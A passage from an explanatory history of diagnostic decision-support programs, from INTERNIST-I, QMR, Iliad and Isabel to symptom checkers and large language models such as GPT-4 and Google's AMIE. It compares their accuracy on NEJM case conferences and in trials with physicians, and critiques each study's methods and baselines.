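| Share of a program's entries that were relevant | 19% to 37% |
| Share of the experts' diagnoses that a program suggested | Less than half, on average |
| Relevant diagnoses the experts had not thought of | About 2 per case |

No program was best on every measure. The best program at finding the correct diagnosis listed it in about 75 of the 105 cases, and the worst in about 55. All four produced lists of mostly irrelevant diagnoses and left out many that the experts thought worth considering.

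These percentages are not comparable with INTERNIST-I's 58%. The 1994 test was easier in one way, because the right disease could be anywhere on a program's list, while in 1982 a tentative diagnosis counted only if it came first. It was harder in another way, because the researchers did not drop a case when a program's knowledge base lacked the disease. A follow-up, *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Berner, Jackson and Algina, 1996), includes a separate score for whether the knowledge base contains the disease. This distinguishes failures where the program needs a new disease profile from those where it has a profile but needs a better one or better scoring.

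The two extra diagnoses per case are the most encouraging result for the programs, because each program added diagnoses that were missing from the ten experts' pooled list but that the experts accepted as relevant. On the 1969 cases, by contrast, INTERNIST-I had trouble with much the same diseases as the doctors. However, calling a suggestion relevant means only that it deserves thought. It may be wrong, and the physician may have to order a test to find out.

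### A grade of C

NEJM's editor-in-chief, Jerome Kassirer, wrote the accompanying editorial, titled "A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis — The Grade: C". He had helped to build the Present Illness Program in the 1970s.

A C is hard to dispute as a grade for the lists themselves. Although they were as long as Schwartz and his colleagues had predicted in 1987, they omitted the correct disease in three to five cases out of ten, so they couldn't reassure a doctor that nothing had been overlooked.

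The test had no physician baseline. The experts had written the cases and knew their outcomes, so their lists served as the answer key. Nobody gave the same summaries to doctors who had not seen them, so it is unclear whether a score of 52% to 71% was mediocre or rather good.

The developers argued that the test had measured the wrong thing. Miller's "first principle" for evaluation, set out in a 1992 paper and again in a 1996 editorial, is that clinicians, not programs or evaluators, discover and solve diagnostic problems. On this view, a test should measure how much more a doctor achieves with the program than alone. A list with seven good entries and thirteen useless ones might still be useful if a trained reader can quickly discard the thirteen. Berner and colleagues similarly concluded that the programs were for physicians who could pick out the relevant information and ignore the rest.

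Miller had a commercial interest in QMR because he received royalties from it, though he says he gave most of them to charity. His principle also makes it harder to show that a program has failed, because its defenders can always blame the reader for a bad list. But the principle does lead to a testable claim.

### Do physicians do better with a program?

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested Iliad and QMR at three university medical centers, none of which had helped develop the programs. They recruited 216 people, 72 at each center, with equal numbers of faculty internists, senior residents and fourth-year medical students. Half used Iliad and half used QMR. By then Iliad covered 920 diseases and QMR covered 623.

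After training, each participant received nine of 36 difficult cases, all based on real patients. For each case, they wrote an ordered list of up to six diagnoses, consulted the program, and then wrote a new list. A list counted as correct if it included the right diagnosis in any position. The researchers lost one person's data, which left 1,935 pairs of lists.

Before the consultation, the correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists. Afterward it was on 45.4%, a gain of about six percentage points. The net gain hides a good deal of movement in both directions:

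| | Correct diagnosis on the second list | Not on the second list |
|---|---|---|
| **On the first list** | 647 | 117 |
| **Not on the first list** | 232 | 939 |

Participants who had missed the diagnosis found it with the program's help about one time in five, but those who already had it lost it more than one time in seven. In almost half of all the cases, the correct diagnosis was missing both before and after they used the program. Gains outnumbered losses, whereas random changes would have produced about as many of each, so a real improvement seems clear.

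Students gained most from the programs. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a later trial with family doctors, recalculated the result without the students and found that the residents and faculty improved from 46.4% to 50.8%. This implies that the students improved from about 26% to about 35%, roughly twice the doctors' gain, but they still did worse with a program than the doctors did without one. Friedman and colleagues saw a possible role for the programs in teaching, which is also where Iliad had been used.

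QMR helped more than Iliad. Friedman and colleagues also graded the quality of each list and expressed the improvement as an effect size, the average change relative to the spread of the scores. It was 0.45 for QMR and 0.20 for Iliad. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Iliad covered about 50% more diseases than QMR and reported actual probabilities, so broader coverage and a more rigorous method were not enough to make a program more helpful.

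Every participant consulted a program, and no control group reconsidered the cases without one. Some participants would presumably have improved their lists by rereading the case, so the six-point gain may overstate what the programs contributed.

The trial also provides a rough physician baseline, which was missing in 1994. Residents and faculty working without a program included the correct diagnosis on 46% of their lists, while the four programs had included it for 52% to 71% of Berner's cases. This doesn't show that the programs were better, because the cases were different and the physicians' lists of six diagnoses were much shorter than the programs' lists. But it suggests that the programs' grade of C was not low by the standards of the physicians who would use them.

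### How a correct diagnosis gets lost

The 117 diagnoses may have been lost because participants found the program's suggestions of a wrong disease convincing. The limit of six may also have contributed, because a participant with a full list had to remove a diagnosis to add one of the program's suggestions.

Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999) studied QMR in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, giving written cases to 108 physicians, mostly internists and family doctors. They sorted the cases by difficulty and by how good QMR's information on each could be, since a trial that happens to include many cases the program handles well will make it look better than it is.

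In *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision support system*, Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003) recorded what QMR users saw on the screen. Seventy internal medicine residents received two to four hours of training and could then use QMR as they pleased for two months. Each then worked through four rare or atypical cases, first alone and then with QMR, and saved the last screen they had looked at. The researchers had chosen cases in which a skilled user could get the correct diagnosis into QMR's top 20. After a few files were lost, 272 cases remained for analysis.

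Residents who had already thought of the correct disease were more likely to get QMR to list it among its first ten diagnoses. This may be partly because some cases were easier for both the residents and the program. But the residents also chose what to enter, and someone who suspects endocarditis will naturally enter the findings that point to it. The program's output then partly reflects what the user already thought. This is the weak point in the case against the Greek Oracle, because the program is least likely to show the correct disease to the doctors who most need it suggested.

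The residents were also reluctant to abandon their initial diagnoses. When they did change their lists, the change depended on whether QMR ranked the correct diagnosis in its top ten. Seeing it there could help a resident correct a mistake, but a list without it could lead a resident to drop a correct diagnosis. A physician who doesn't yet know the diagnosis can't tell which is happening.

One remedy is to show the suggestions before the doctor has formed an opinion. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* did this with simulated patients, and accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points. That is slightly more than the 4.4 points residents and faculty had gained from a full consultation with Iliad or QMR, and it took much less work.

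### Why few doctors used the programs

In the year of Berner's comparison, Miller (1994) wrote in *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems* that articles on the subject tended to open with the same disclaimer, that no diagnostic system was in widespread use after many years and millions of dollars. He agreed that this was true of any single system but thought it was misleading about the state of the art.

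Time was an obvious obstacle. QMR answered simple questions quickly, but a full case analysis could require 6 to 200 findings. The user had to look up each one in a vocabulary that eventually reached about 5,000 terms, with entries such as "abdomen pain right upper quadrant exacerbated by exercise". None of the findings transferred automatically from the patient's chart. The program then produced a long list of diagnoses, most of them irrelevant if Berner's results are a guide. A doctor also had to recognize that a case called for help, and doctors who are confident in a wrong diagnosis don't seek a second opinion.

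Miller puts more weight on training. Before QMR went on sale, the American College of Physicians let the team give free copies to doctors who attended a tutorial at its annual meeting. The team found that doctors expected functions QMR did not have and did not imagine some of the functions it had. Very capable clinicians could not use it productively after an hour's lecture. The tutorial took three half-days, and only people who typed in their own problems, with an experienced user beside them, went on using the program. Miller suspects that sales later faltered because buyers did not get this kind of instruction. He may be right, but the residents in the 2003 study had training and two months of access and still stuck to their first diagnoses.

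Keeping the knowledge base up to date was a problem for the developers. Miller puts the total work on the INTERNIST-I and QMR knowledge base at about 50 person-years. The team aimed to review the literature on each disease every five to ten years, which meant reviewing 60 to 120 of the roughly 600 diseases a year. Writing a disease profile took two to four weeks. If a review took as long as writing the original profile, reviews alone would have kept roughly three to ten people busy full time.

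People other than Myers could have maintained the knowledge base. In an experiment that Nunzia Giuse and colleagues published in 1993, clinical experts at seven sites each wrote a profile of perinephric abscess, a pocket of infection around the kidney. They all started from the same 109 articles and used the same software, and their profiles were remarkably similar. But someone had to pay for the maintenance. Funding agencies pay for new research, and as Miller explains, they eventually stop regarding the upkeep of a finished program as research.

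QMR became a commercial product instead. Masarie left the University of Pittsburgh in 1990 to found a company that sold it, and First DataBank, a Hearst Corporation subsidiary, bought the company a year or two later. Sales and support ended in the early 2000s. The hospital that built DXplain kept it and licensed it by subscription to medical schools, hospitals and group practices. DXplain has been in use since 1987, and in 2025 *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* compared it with two LLMs.

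## Web search, Isabel and symptom checkers, 2000 to 2022

Users of the older programs had to look up each finding in the program's own vocabulary. Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006) write in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* that this often took more than 15 minutes per case. From about 2000, web-based tools let the user type "fever, new heart murmur, weight loss" and searched texts about diseases for those words. Someone still had to decide which of a case's many findings to type, and the test results from these years depend a good deal on who chose them.

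### Googling the conference cases

*Googling for a diagnosis* (Tang and Ng, 2006) tested Google, the most popular of these tools, although it was not built for medicine. The idea came partly from the father of a 16-year-old water polo player with a blood clot. Tang had started to explain that the cause was uncertain when the father, who had googled the symptoms, named the syndrome and described the treatment.

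The two Australian doctors used the 26 diagnostic cases in NEJM's Case Records for 2005. They read each case only as far as the differential diagnosis, agreed on three to five search terms and entered them into Google. They preferred unusual combinations, such as "cardiac arrest sleep". They then read through the results, usually the first three pages, and chose up to three diagnoses that were prominent and seemed to fit the case. The search counted as a success if any of these was right, which happened in 15 of the 26 cases (58%, 95% confidence interval 38% to 77%).

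This is the score of two doctors using a search engine, a trainee in respiratory and sleep medicine and a rheumatologist. They admit that they sometimes recognized the disease from the printed case, which could have influenced their search terms. They tried to score the searches strictly. In one case they recognized "hot tub lung", an allergic lung disease set off by bacteria, but counted the search as a failure because Google had given prominence only to the broader disease. They didn't report how many cases they could have solved without Google, so the study doesn't show how much the searches helped.

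The journal had also published the cases and their answers before Tang and Ng chose their search terms. A search for a rare combination of findings might therefore have led to a page about the case itself, and Tang and Ng don't mention excluding such pages.

Later experiments recorded people's answers with and without a search. In *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students*, a 2025 study from Japan, students were right 63.6% of the time without Google and 76.2% with it. In *Patients' Use of the Internet to Find Reliable Medical Information*, from 2019, members of the public read a description of a minor ailment. Of the 155 who gave a diagnosis both before and after searching, 11% were right before and 44% after. Only four dropped a correct answer. These gains are larger than the six points that Iliad and QMR produced in 1999, but minor ailments are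 much easier to look up than the diseases in that trial.

### How Isabel matches a case to a disease

The program Isabel is named after a girl whose doctors missed a dangerous infection, necrotizing fasciitis, when she had chickenpox at the age of three. Her parents, Jason and Charlotte Maude, founded the project in 1999 with a physician, Joseph Britto. He explains how the program works in PSNet's *In Conversation with...Joseph Britto, MD* (2007):

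1. The developers arranged about 10,000 diseases and conditions in a tree. Toxic shock syndrome, for example, sits under infections with staphylococci or streptococci, which sit under bacterial infections.
2. They attached text from textbooks and journals to the diseases, close to 100,000 documents in all.
3. When a user types in a patient's findings, the program treats synonyms as the same idea, so "fever" also finds "pyrexia" and "febrile".
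4. It searches the documents for those ideas and lists the diseases whose text matches best.
5. Rules adjust the list for age, sex, pregnancy and region. Fever with a rash brings up Rocky Mountain spotted fever in North America, while meningococcal disease ranks much higher in Britain, and measles does in India.

The regional rules do roughly what Ledley and Lusted wanted local priors to do. Otherwise the program has no equivalent of INTERNIST-I's numbers, so nobody had to spend weeks writing a profile for each disease. But a good match shows only that a disease's description mentions the patient's findings, not how many patients with the disease have them.

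Describing a patient in free text also had limits. *A Qualitative Review of Differential Diagnosis Generators* (Bond, Schwartz and colleagues, 2010) notes that Isabel could not accept numbers and ignored negative findings. A user had to enter a white cell count of 36.7 as "increased white cell count" and could not tell the program that the patient had no fever. Warner's program could already use absent findings in 1961.

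Isabel covered only children's diseases at first, and its makers described it as a reminder system rather than an oracle. Ramnarayan and colleagues tested it as a reminder system with 76 British pediatricians and medical students. For each simulated case, participants typed in the findings they thought mattered and wrote down their diagnoses, tests and treatments. They then saw ten suggestions from Isabel and could revise their answers. Because they could not reread the case, any improvement is less likely to have come from second thoughts than in the trial of Iliad and QMR.

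Participants completed about ten cases each. In an average of 5.5 cases, they initially left out at least one diagnosis that a panel considered necessary for safe care. After they saw Isabel's suggestions, the average fell to 5.0. Consulting Isabel typically added one minute. One participant overlooked meningitis, saw it among the suggestions and still left it out. Britto was one of the researchers.

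### Key findings or the whole text

By 2008 Isabel also covered adults. In *Performance of a Web-Based Clinical Diagnosis Support System for Internists*, Graber and Mathew (2008) tested it on 50 consecutive internal medicine cases from NEJM, entering each case in two ways. When they typed in three to six key findings, which took less than a minute, the correct diagnosis was among Isabel's 30 suggestions in 48 cases (96%). When they pasted in the entire case history, which took seconds, it was among the suggestions in 37 (74%).

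Selecting findings may have helped by removing distractions. A full case history includes many normal results, which a program that ignores negative findings can't use. But the investigator who chose the key findings already knew the diagnosis. Someone who knows that the patient has endocarditis will type in the murmur and leave out the low iron. The test can't separate this effect from that of removing distractions, because nobody chose findings without knowing the diagnosis.

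The 74% is therefore a better estimate of what Isabel could do by itself, although it is generous to count a diagnosis that appears anywhere in a list of 30. A doctor using Isabel without knowing the diagnosis might have scored higher by leaving out irrelevant details, or lower by leaving out important ones.

### Four programs and a lasting scale

Bond, Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Differential Diagnosis Generators*, identified 23 programs and tested the four that met their requirements, such as covering general medicine and listing diagnoses rather than articles. Medical students entered the findings from 20 test cases. According to the blog Real Psychiatry, ten were consecutive diagnostic cases from NEJM's 2010 Case Records. The others came from the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, a study course for internists. The table shows each program's mean on what later became known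 as the Bond score.

| Program | How it produced its list | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabel | Matched typed findings to text about each disease | 3.45 | 2.53 to 4.37 |
| DXplain | Used numbers for how common, suggestive and important each finding is | 3.45 | 2.63 to 4.27 |
| Diagnosis Pro | Grouped diseases by category without ranking them | 2.65 | 1.75 to 3.55 |
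| PEPID | Counted and weighted the matching findings | 1.70 | 0.71 to 2.69 |

DXplain, with a scoring method from the 1980s, tied with Isabel. Free text had made data entry much faster, but these results don't show that it made the diagnoses more accurate. With only 20 cases, the intervals are too wide to rule out a real difference in either direction. A later test on 117 published cases favored the older method. *An open access medical knowledge base* (2019) reports that the developers' own prototype performed about as well as DXplain and better than Isabel.

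Bond and colleagues' abstract describes the scale as one to five, but the lowest grade must have been zero. PEPID found the exact diagnosis, worth five points, in 5 of the 20 cases (25%). If the other 15 had each earned at least one point, its mean would have been at least 2.0, but it was 1.70.

Researchers kept using the scale after most interest in the four programs had faded. Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023), in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, used it to grade the LLM GPT-4 on NEJM conferences, and *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* adopted it from both papers. It appealed to LLM researchers partly because it gave credit for near misses. It also let them compare their results with older scores without running the older programs.

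Such comparisons are rough because the cases and graders differ. Kanjee and colleagues give the earlier program's mean score as 3.8, while the highest mean in Bond's abstract is 3.45, presumably because Kanjee's group counted only some of the 20 cases. Grading also involves judgment, and the two physicians who scored GPT-4's lists gave the same grade 66% of the time.

### Faster programs that doctors still seldom used

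*The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a 2016 review by Nicholas Riches and colleagues, covers 36 articles on 11 programs, six of which were no longer on sale. In the pooled results, the programs listed the correct diagnosis in 70% of cases on average. Isabel listed it in 89%, a higher rate than the four programs from the 1980s and 1990s.

Isabel's lead may be partly due to who tested it. Ramnarayan's group wrote four of the nine articles on the program, and according to a disclosure in *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, Ramnarayan and Britto held shares in the company that sold it. Several of the studies also dealt with sick children rather than difficult adult cases. Riches and colleagues found a high risk of bias across the field, especially in how researchers chose their cases.

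The 70% figure also depends on long lists of diagnoses. Meditel and QMR returned between 40 and 50 diagnoses on average in the studies that counted them, and Isabel returned 13 in one study and 30 in another. Only two studies reported how often the correct diagnosis came first. QMR listed it first in 23% of cases, and RECONSIDER, a program tested in a 1985 study, did so in 28%. In the seven studies that compared a program with clinicians or students, the programs did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Five studies compared users' diagnoses before and after consulting a program and found a small improvement.

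Riches and colleagues also collected data on how long the programs took to use, which many people had blamed for doctors' lack of interest. A case took 22 minutes with Meditel, 30 with DXplain and up to four hours with QMR, but only from under a minute to six minutes with Isabel. Slow data entry can't have been the only obstacle, though, because when one study gave clinicians open access to Isabel, only 7.9% reported using it more than once a week.

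Britto blamed overconfidence. He cited research by Charles Friedman, who had led the trial of Iliad and QMR. In cases where confidence in a diagnosis didn't match whether it was right, residents were overconfident 41% of the time, faculty 36% and students 25%. Britto therefore wanted Isabel to take findings directly from the electronic medical record and show suggestions without waiting for a request.

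IBM was promoting its question-answering computer Watson for medical use during these years. Riches and colleagues searched 16 databases and reviewed 11 programs, but Watson was not among them, so their review has no accuracy figure for it as a general diagnosis generator to compare with Isabel's or DXplain's. They excluded tools for a single disease or specialty, so narrower tests of Watson may exist.

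### Two programs and three sources of cases

Fritz, Kleinhans and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases*, used a stricter limit, counting only the first ten suggestions. They compared Isabel with Memem7, a program two of them had developed. Memem7 searches a network of about 560,000 linked medical concepts. One researcher chose the search terms for every case, but the paper doesn't say whether that person knew the diagnoses.

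| Source of the cases | Cases with an expert diagnosis | Isabel | Memem7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM case reports | 50 | 34 (68%) | 28 (56%) |
| German-language online forum for doctors | 46 | 34 (74%) | 15 (33%) |
| Pathology consultations from Afghanistan | 74 | 22 (30%) | 40 (54%) |

Isabel's 68% is well below the 96% it scored in 2008, when the correct diagnosis could be anywhere among 30 suggestions and the person entering the findings knew the diagnosis. It is also well below the 96% accuracy within the first ten suggestions that Isabel Healthcare advertises on its *Isabel DDx Companion* page.

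The programs' relative performance depended on the source of the cases. Isabel did clearly better on cases from the doctors' forum, while Memem7 did clearly better on the Afghan cases, which were largely descriptions of tissue. Fritz and colleagues suspect this was because Memem7's developers had concentrated on pathology. The two programs scored fairly similarly on the NEJM cases, so a test using only those would not have revealed either difference.

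The programs also often succeeded on different cases. Isabel found the correct diagnosis in 90 of the 170 cases and Memem7 in 83, but both found it in only 46. At least one program therefore found it in 127 cases (75%), though a doctor would have had to read up to 20 suggestions to benefit.

Two doctors from the research team also tried the NEJM cases and identified 14 of the 50 diagnoses (28%). This is a weak physician baseline, since Fritz and colleagues call the two non-experts and one of them was a developer of Memem7. Kanjee and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the programs rather than with these doctors. They tested GPT-4 on a different set of cases, and its lists included the correct diagnosis in 64% of them. They quote the programs' range as 58% to 68%, but the lower figure should be 56%. Isabel's 68% is slightly higher than GPT-4's result, but the two are hard to compare because the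 cases differed and the search terms were hand-picked.

### Symptom checkers for the public

Symptom checkers are websites and apps that suggest diagnoses to patients or advise them whether to seek care. *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) tested 23 free symptom checkers on 45 vignettes (written summaries of a patient's case). A third described emergencies, such as a blood clot in the lung. Another third described problems that need a doctor less urgently, such as a middle-ear infection, and the rest described problems people can treat themselves, such as a cold.

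The symptom checkers put the correct diagnosis first in 34% of the evaluations and among the first 20 in 58%. Their advice on where to seek care was right 57% of the time. It was right for 80% of emergencies but only 33% of the cases suitable for self-care, because the checkers tended to make the safer mistake of sending people to a doctor unnecessarily. The accuracy of the advice ranged from 33% for the worst checker to 78% for the best.

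In 2016 Semigran's group compared these results with those of physicians. According to the 2019 review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 72.1% of cases, compared with 34% for the checkers, and among their first three in 84.3%, compared with 51.2%. The physicians' first answer was correct more often than the checkers' lists of up to 20 diagnoses had contained the correct one in the 2015 test.

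The answer key for such vignettes is less certain than an autopsy diagnosis. Imperial College London's *Clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance of online symptom checkers* reports that independent physicians disagreed considerably about the right answers to symptom-checker vignettes. Some of the checkers' "errors" may therefore be answers that other doctors would accept. But the same uncertainty applies to the physicians' answers, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 38 percentage points.

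There is also little evidence that the checkers soon caught up. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, a follow-up to the 2015 study, cites a study that tested four checkers on eye problems in 2018 and again in 2020 and found no improvement. It also explains that most other tests since 2015 used different methods to select apps or different definitions of urgency, so their results can't be compared directly with those of the 2015 study.

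### Why physicians won on the vignettes

Programs had done respectably on the NEJM conferences, often matching or beating the doctors in the same study. The most obvious difference between those cases and the vignettes is difficulty. Doctors see ear infections and colds constantly, but may never have seen the disease in a conference case. In the 1999 trial of Iliad and QMR, residents and faculty working alone included the correct diagnosis on only 46% of their lists of up to six. Physicians did far better on the vignettes with half as many guesses. Programs also do better on easier cases, as Riches and colleagues found, but they apparently improve less than doctors do.

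Semigran's group also used scoring that was less favorable to programs, comparing their first answers with doctors' first answers and their top three with doctors' top three. In 2008, Isabel had received credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere in a list of 30, while a discussant at a conference usually commits to one answer. Under the scoring Semigran's group used, the programs for doctors might not have looked much better than the symptom checkers, since QMR had put the correct diagnosis first in only 23% of cases and RECONSIDER in only 28%.

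A symptom checker also has to work without a doctor choosing its input. Tang and Ng picked distinctive phrases to enter into Google, and Graber and Mathew, who knew the correct diagnosis, picked key findings to enter into Isabel. A member of the public with chest pain doesn't know which details suggest a clot in the lung, and may not mention a swollen calf unless the checker asks. Isabel was also one of the 23 symptom checkers in the 2015 test, according to *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*.

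## Language models on the conference cases, 2023 to 2026

To run Case 30-1969 on INTERNIST-I, a user had to turn the printed case into 65 entries from the program's vocabulary. With a large language model, the user pastes in the text of the case up to the point where the discussant begins, asks for the likely diagnoses, and gets a ranked list in ordinary English. The model does not choose from a prewritten list of diseases.

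An LLM writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, each time calculating what is likely to come next. The calculation uses billions of stored numbers, which the developers set by having the model predict the next word across a very large body of text. Further training gets it to follow instructions. Its ability to link a fever and a new murmur to endocarditis comes from the textbooks, articles and web pages in its training text, rather than from a disease profile it can look up.

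LLMs lack several of the older programs' limits. Isabel could not accept numbers and ignored negative findings, but a user can give an LLM both. The 1982 test left out 23 of 42 cases because each involved a disease for which INTERNIST-I had no profile, whereas an LLM can name any disease its training text describes. An LLM's diagnoses can also be very specific. For a patient whose diabetes came from a cancer drug, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, answered "Pembrolizumab-induced diabetes mellitus".

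Mistakes became harder to trace with LLMs. When INTERNIST-I wrongly explained away a patient's low potassium, its developers could find the line in the disease profile that caused the error. An LLM has no such line, and Kanjee and colleagues call GPT-4 a diagnostic "black box". An LLM's training text may also contain the test cases and their answers.

### GPT-4 on the conferences

Kanjee's group, three physicians in Boston, developed their prompt for GPT-4 on the first seven conference cases of 2023, then tested the model on the cases from 2021 and 2022, each in a new chat. They excluded 4 of the 80 cases because they were not diagnostic puzzles and 6 because they were too long for a single chat. GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis first in 27 of the remaining 70 cases (39%) and somewhere on its list in 45 (64%). The lists averaged nine diagnoses, and the correct one, when included, had an average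 position of 2.5.

Even if the six excluded long cases all count as failures, GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis in 59% of cases, so the exclusions matter much less than they did for INTERNIST-I. Its average Bond score was 4.2 out of 5. It scored 4 for a patient with a *Listeria* infection of the heart muscle, with a list that put Lyme disease of the heart first and included several other heart infections, but not *Listeria*. It scored 0 for a patient with a rare form of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle, because it put a fungal infection first and listed nothing close to the correct diagnosis.

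Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, ran GPT-4 four times on each of 75 consecutive cases from January 2022 to November 2023. The correct diagnosis was on the list 68% of the time, about as often as in Kanjee's earlier study, but it came first only 22% of the time. Memorization probably doesn't explain why Kanjee's first-place rate was higher. Perhaps a third of Kanjee's cases were published before September 2021, when most of GPT-4's training text ended, but having seen them should have raised both of that study's scores, and only the first-place score was higher. The two studies differed in the wording of the request, the mix of cases and the strictness of the graders, and any of these could have affected which diagnosis counted as a correct first choice.

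GPT-4's answers also varied from run to run. It listed about nine diagnoses in a single run, but about fifteen different ones across all four. A physician who asks once therefore sees only some of the diagnoses it might list.

Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues also compared GPT-4's lists with the discussants' own, which few studies have done. The discussants mentioned about 17 diagnoses per case. On average, 22% of the diagnoses on the two lists combined appeared on both, or roughly five per case. The discussants therefore hadn't mentioned much of what GPT-4 suggested, though the researchers don't report how much of it was sensible.

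The odds that GPT-4 listed the correct disease rose by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in the number of articles about it. How common the disease was made little difference, and if anything GPT-4 did slightly worse on common ones. An LLM's priors seem to be closer to how often people write about each disease than to how common it is among local patients, which is what Ledley and Lusted wanted priors to reflect. This does little harm at a conference, where rare diseases are normal, but it could mislead a doctor in a general clinic.

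### Did GPT-4 beat 99.98% of readers?

Neither study gave the cases to physicians. A third study from 2023, by Eriksen, Møller and Ryg in Denmark, used readers of a medical journal as its baseline. Hagen describes it in *GPT-4 outperformed 99.98% of simulated human readers in diagnosing complex clinical cases*. The journal had put 38 difficult cases online, each with a poll offering six possible diagnoses, and readers had cast 248,614 votes. Given the same options, GPT-4 chose correctly in an average of 21.8 cases (57%) over five runs, while the readers averaged 13.7 (36%).

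The figure of 99.98% comes from a simulation. The researchers seem to have had only the vote totals for each case, not any individual's answers across all 38, so they used the totals to create 10,000 simulated readers. How well the best of them do depends on whether the simulation assumes that a reader who gets one case right is more likely to get the next one right.

Suppose there are four cases, half the readers answer each one correctly, and a program gets three right. If the answers are independent, like coin tosses, one reader in sixteen (about 6%) gets all four right and beats the program. If the same half of the readers are right every time, 50% beat it, even though the vote totals are the same.

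If answers are independent, the imaginary readers differ only in luck, and a specialist has the same expected score as a first-year student. Their scores would bunch around 13.7 cases, with a standard deviation of at most 3, so GPT-4's lead of 8 cases puts it above nearly all of them. Real readers also differ in skill, which spreads their scores out. Hagen reports that GPT-4 still beat 72% of readers when the researchers assumed the strongest possible correlation between answers. The true figure lies between 72% and 99.98%.

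It is also unclear who the readers were. *Jev in Medicine* (2026), which compares a newer model with poll readers on 33 NEJM cases, describes them as self-selected and of unknown expertise. Some may have guessed, with a one-in-six chance of being right. The options also help models. In *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), the average accuracy of 14 models on medical exam questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the answer choices were removed. GPT-4's 57% therefore measures how often it recognized the diagnosis among the options, and is weak evidence of how often it would have thought of the diagnosis without them.

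### Twenty internists, with and without AMIE

Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google recruited physicians for their study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, which appeared as a preprint in December 2023 and in *Nature* in April 2025. It tested AMIE, a version of Google's general model PaLM 2 with extra training on medical exam questions, conversations between doctors and patients, and summaries of hospital records. The study used 302 conference cases from June 2013 to August 2023, including the 70 that Kanjee's group had used.

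Twenty American internists took part, with a median of nine years' experience. The researchers arranged them in ten pairs and gave each pair a tenth of the cases. For every case, each member of the pair first wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One member, chosen at random, then revised their list using internet search and other ordinary references. The other revised theirs using AMIE and could also use those references, but seldom did.

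AMIE received only the text of the patient's history, typically about a thousand words, while the internists also saw the images and laboratory tables from the patient's admission. A specialist in the relevant field, who had read the full case and its answer, graded all the lists of possible diagnoses without knowing where they came from or that some might be a computer's.

| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in the first ten |
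|---|---|---|
| Internists alone | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Internists with search | 24.3% | 44.4% |
| Internists with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.7% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE's lists were longer than the internists', which had a median of six diagnoses. To test whether this explained AMIE's lead, McDuff's group cut each AMIE list to the length of the physician's list for the same case and reported an accuracy of 59.4%. A shortened list can't score higher than the full one under the same grading, so this figure presumably comes from the automated grader that the team also used. The result still suggests that length explains little of the lead, because AMIE usually ranked the correct diagnosis fairly high when it listed it at all.

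In the table, internists using AMIE finished 7 percentage points ahead of those using search, but they had also started lower. The correct diagnosis was added to 73 lists and lost from 11 with AMIE, compared with 37 and 12 with search. These counts imply that the internists started at about 31% before using AMIE and 36% before using search, so they improved by about 21 points with AMIE and 8 with search. AMIE's advantage over search is probably between the 7-point difference in final scores and the 12-point difference in improvement.

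The same counts allow a rough comparison with the 1999 trial of Iliad and QMR, in which participants who had missed a diagnosis found it with the program's help about one time in five. Internists who had missed it found it with AMIE about one time in three, and search did about as well as the 1990s programs. Internists dropped a correct diagnosis about one time in eight, slightly less often than participants did in 1999. The cases and participants were different, but talking to AMIE in plain English seems to have helped more than consulting the older programs. Revising a list took only about seven minutes with either AMIE or search, although the researchers had already entered the case for the user.

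However, internists using AMIE scored 52%, while AMIE alone scored 59%. McDuff's group thinks the internists held on to their first ideas, as the QMR users had in 2003, and that the study design encouraged this by making them write those ideas down before using AMIE. Some internists also noticed that their follow-up questions could lead AMIE toward conclusions the evidence didn't support. AMIE gave little indication of its uncertainty, so they had to judge for themselves which suggestions to accept.

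### Recruited physicians in place of discussants

The internists in the Google study were a considerably weaker physician baseline than the invited discussants, who were the strongest competitors in the 1982 test of INTERNIST-I. The internists were generalists whom contractors had hired at market rates, with no bonus for accuracy. Nearly half the cases in the Google study were outside internal medicine, including 42 in neurology and 33 in pediatrics.

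The mismatch in specialty doesn't explain AMIE's lead. On the 159 internal medicine cases, the internists' unaided lists included the correct diagnosis 35% of the time, and AMIE's lists included it 62% of the time. Both did worse in pediatrics, the internists at 23% and AMIE at 45%.

AMIE did better than these internists, but that doesn't show it would beat the discussants. By Niebyl's strict count, discussants in 1962, who gave a single final answer, were completely right in 42% of cases. The internists' first choice was right in 16%, and AMIE's in 29%. The cases and the grading had changed in sixty years, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but AMIE may well also have fallen short of the discussants, as INTERNIST-I did. Buckley and colleagues are among the few who have since compared a program's work with the original discussants', though they compared the quality of written discussions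 rather than the number of correct answers.

### o1-preview on 143 cases

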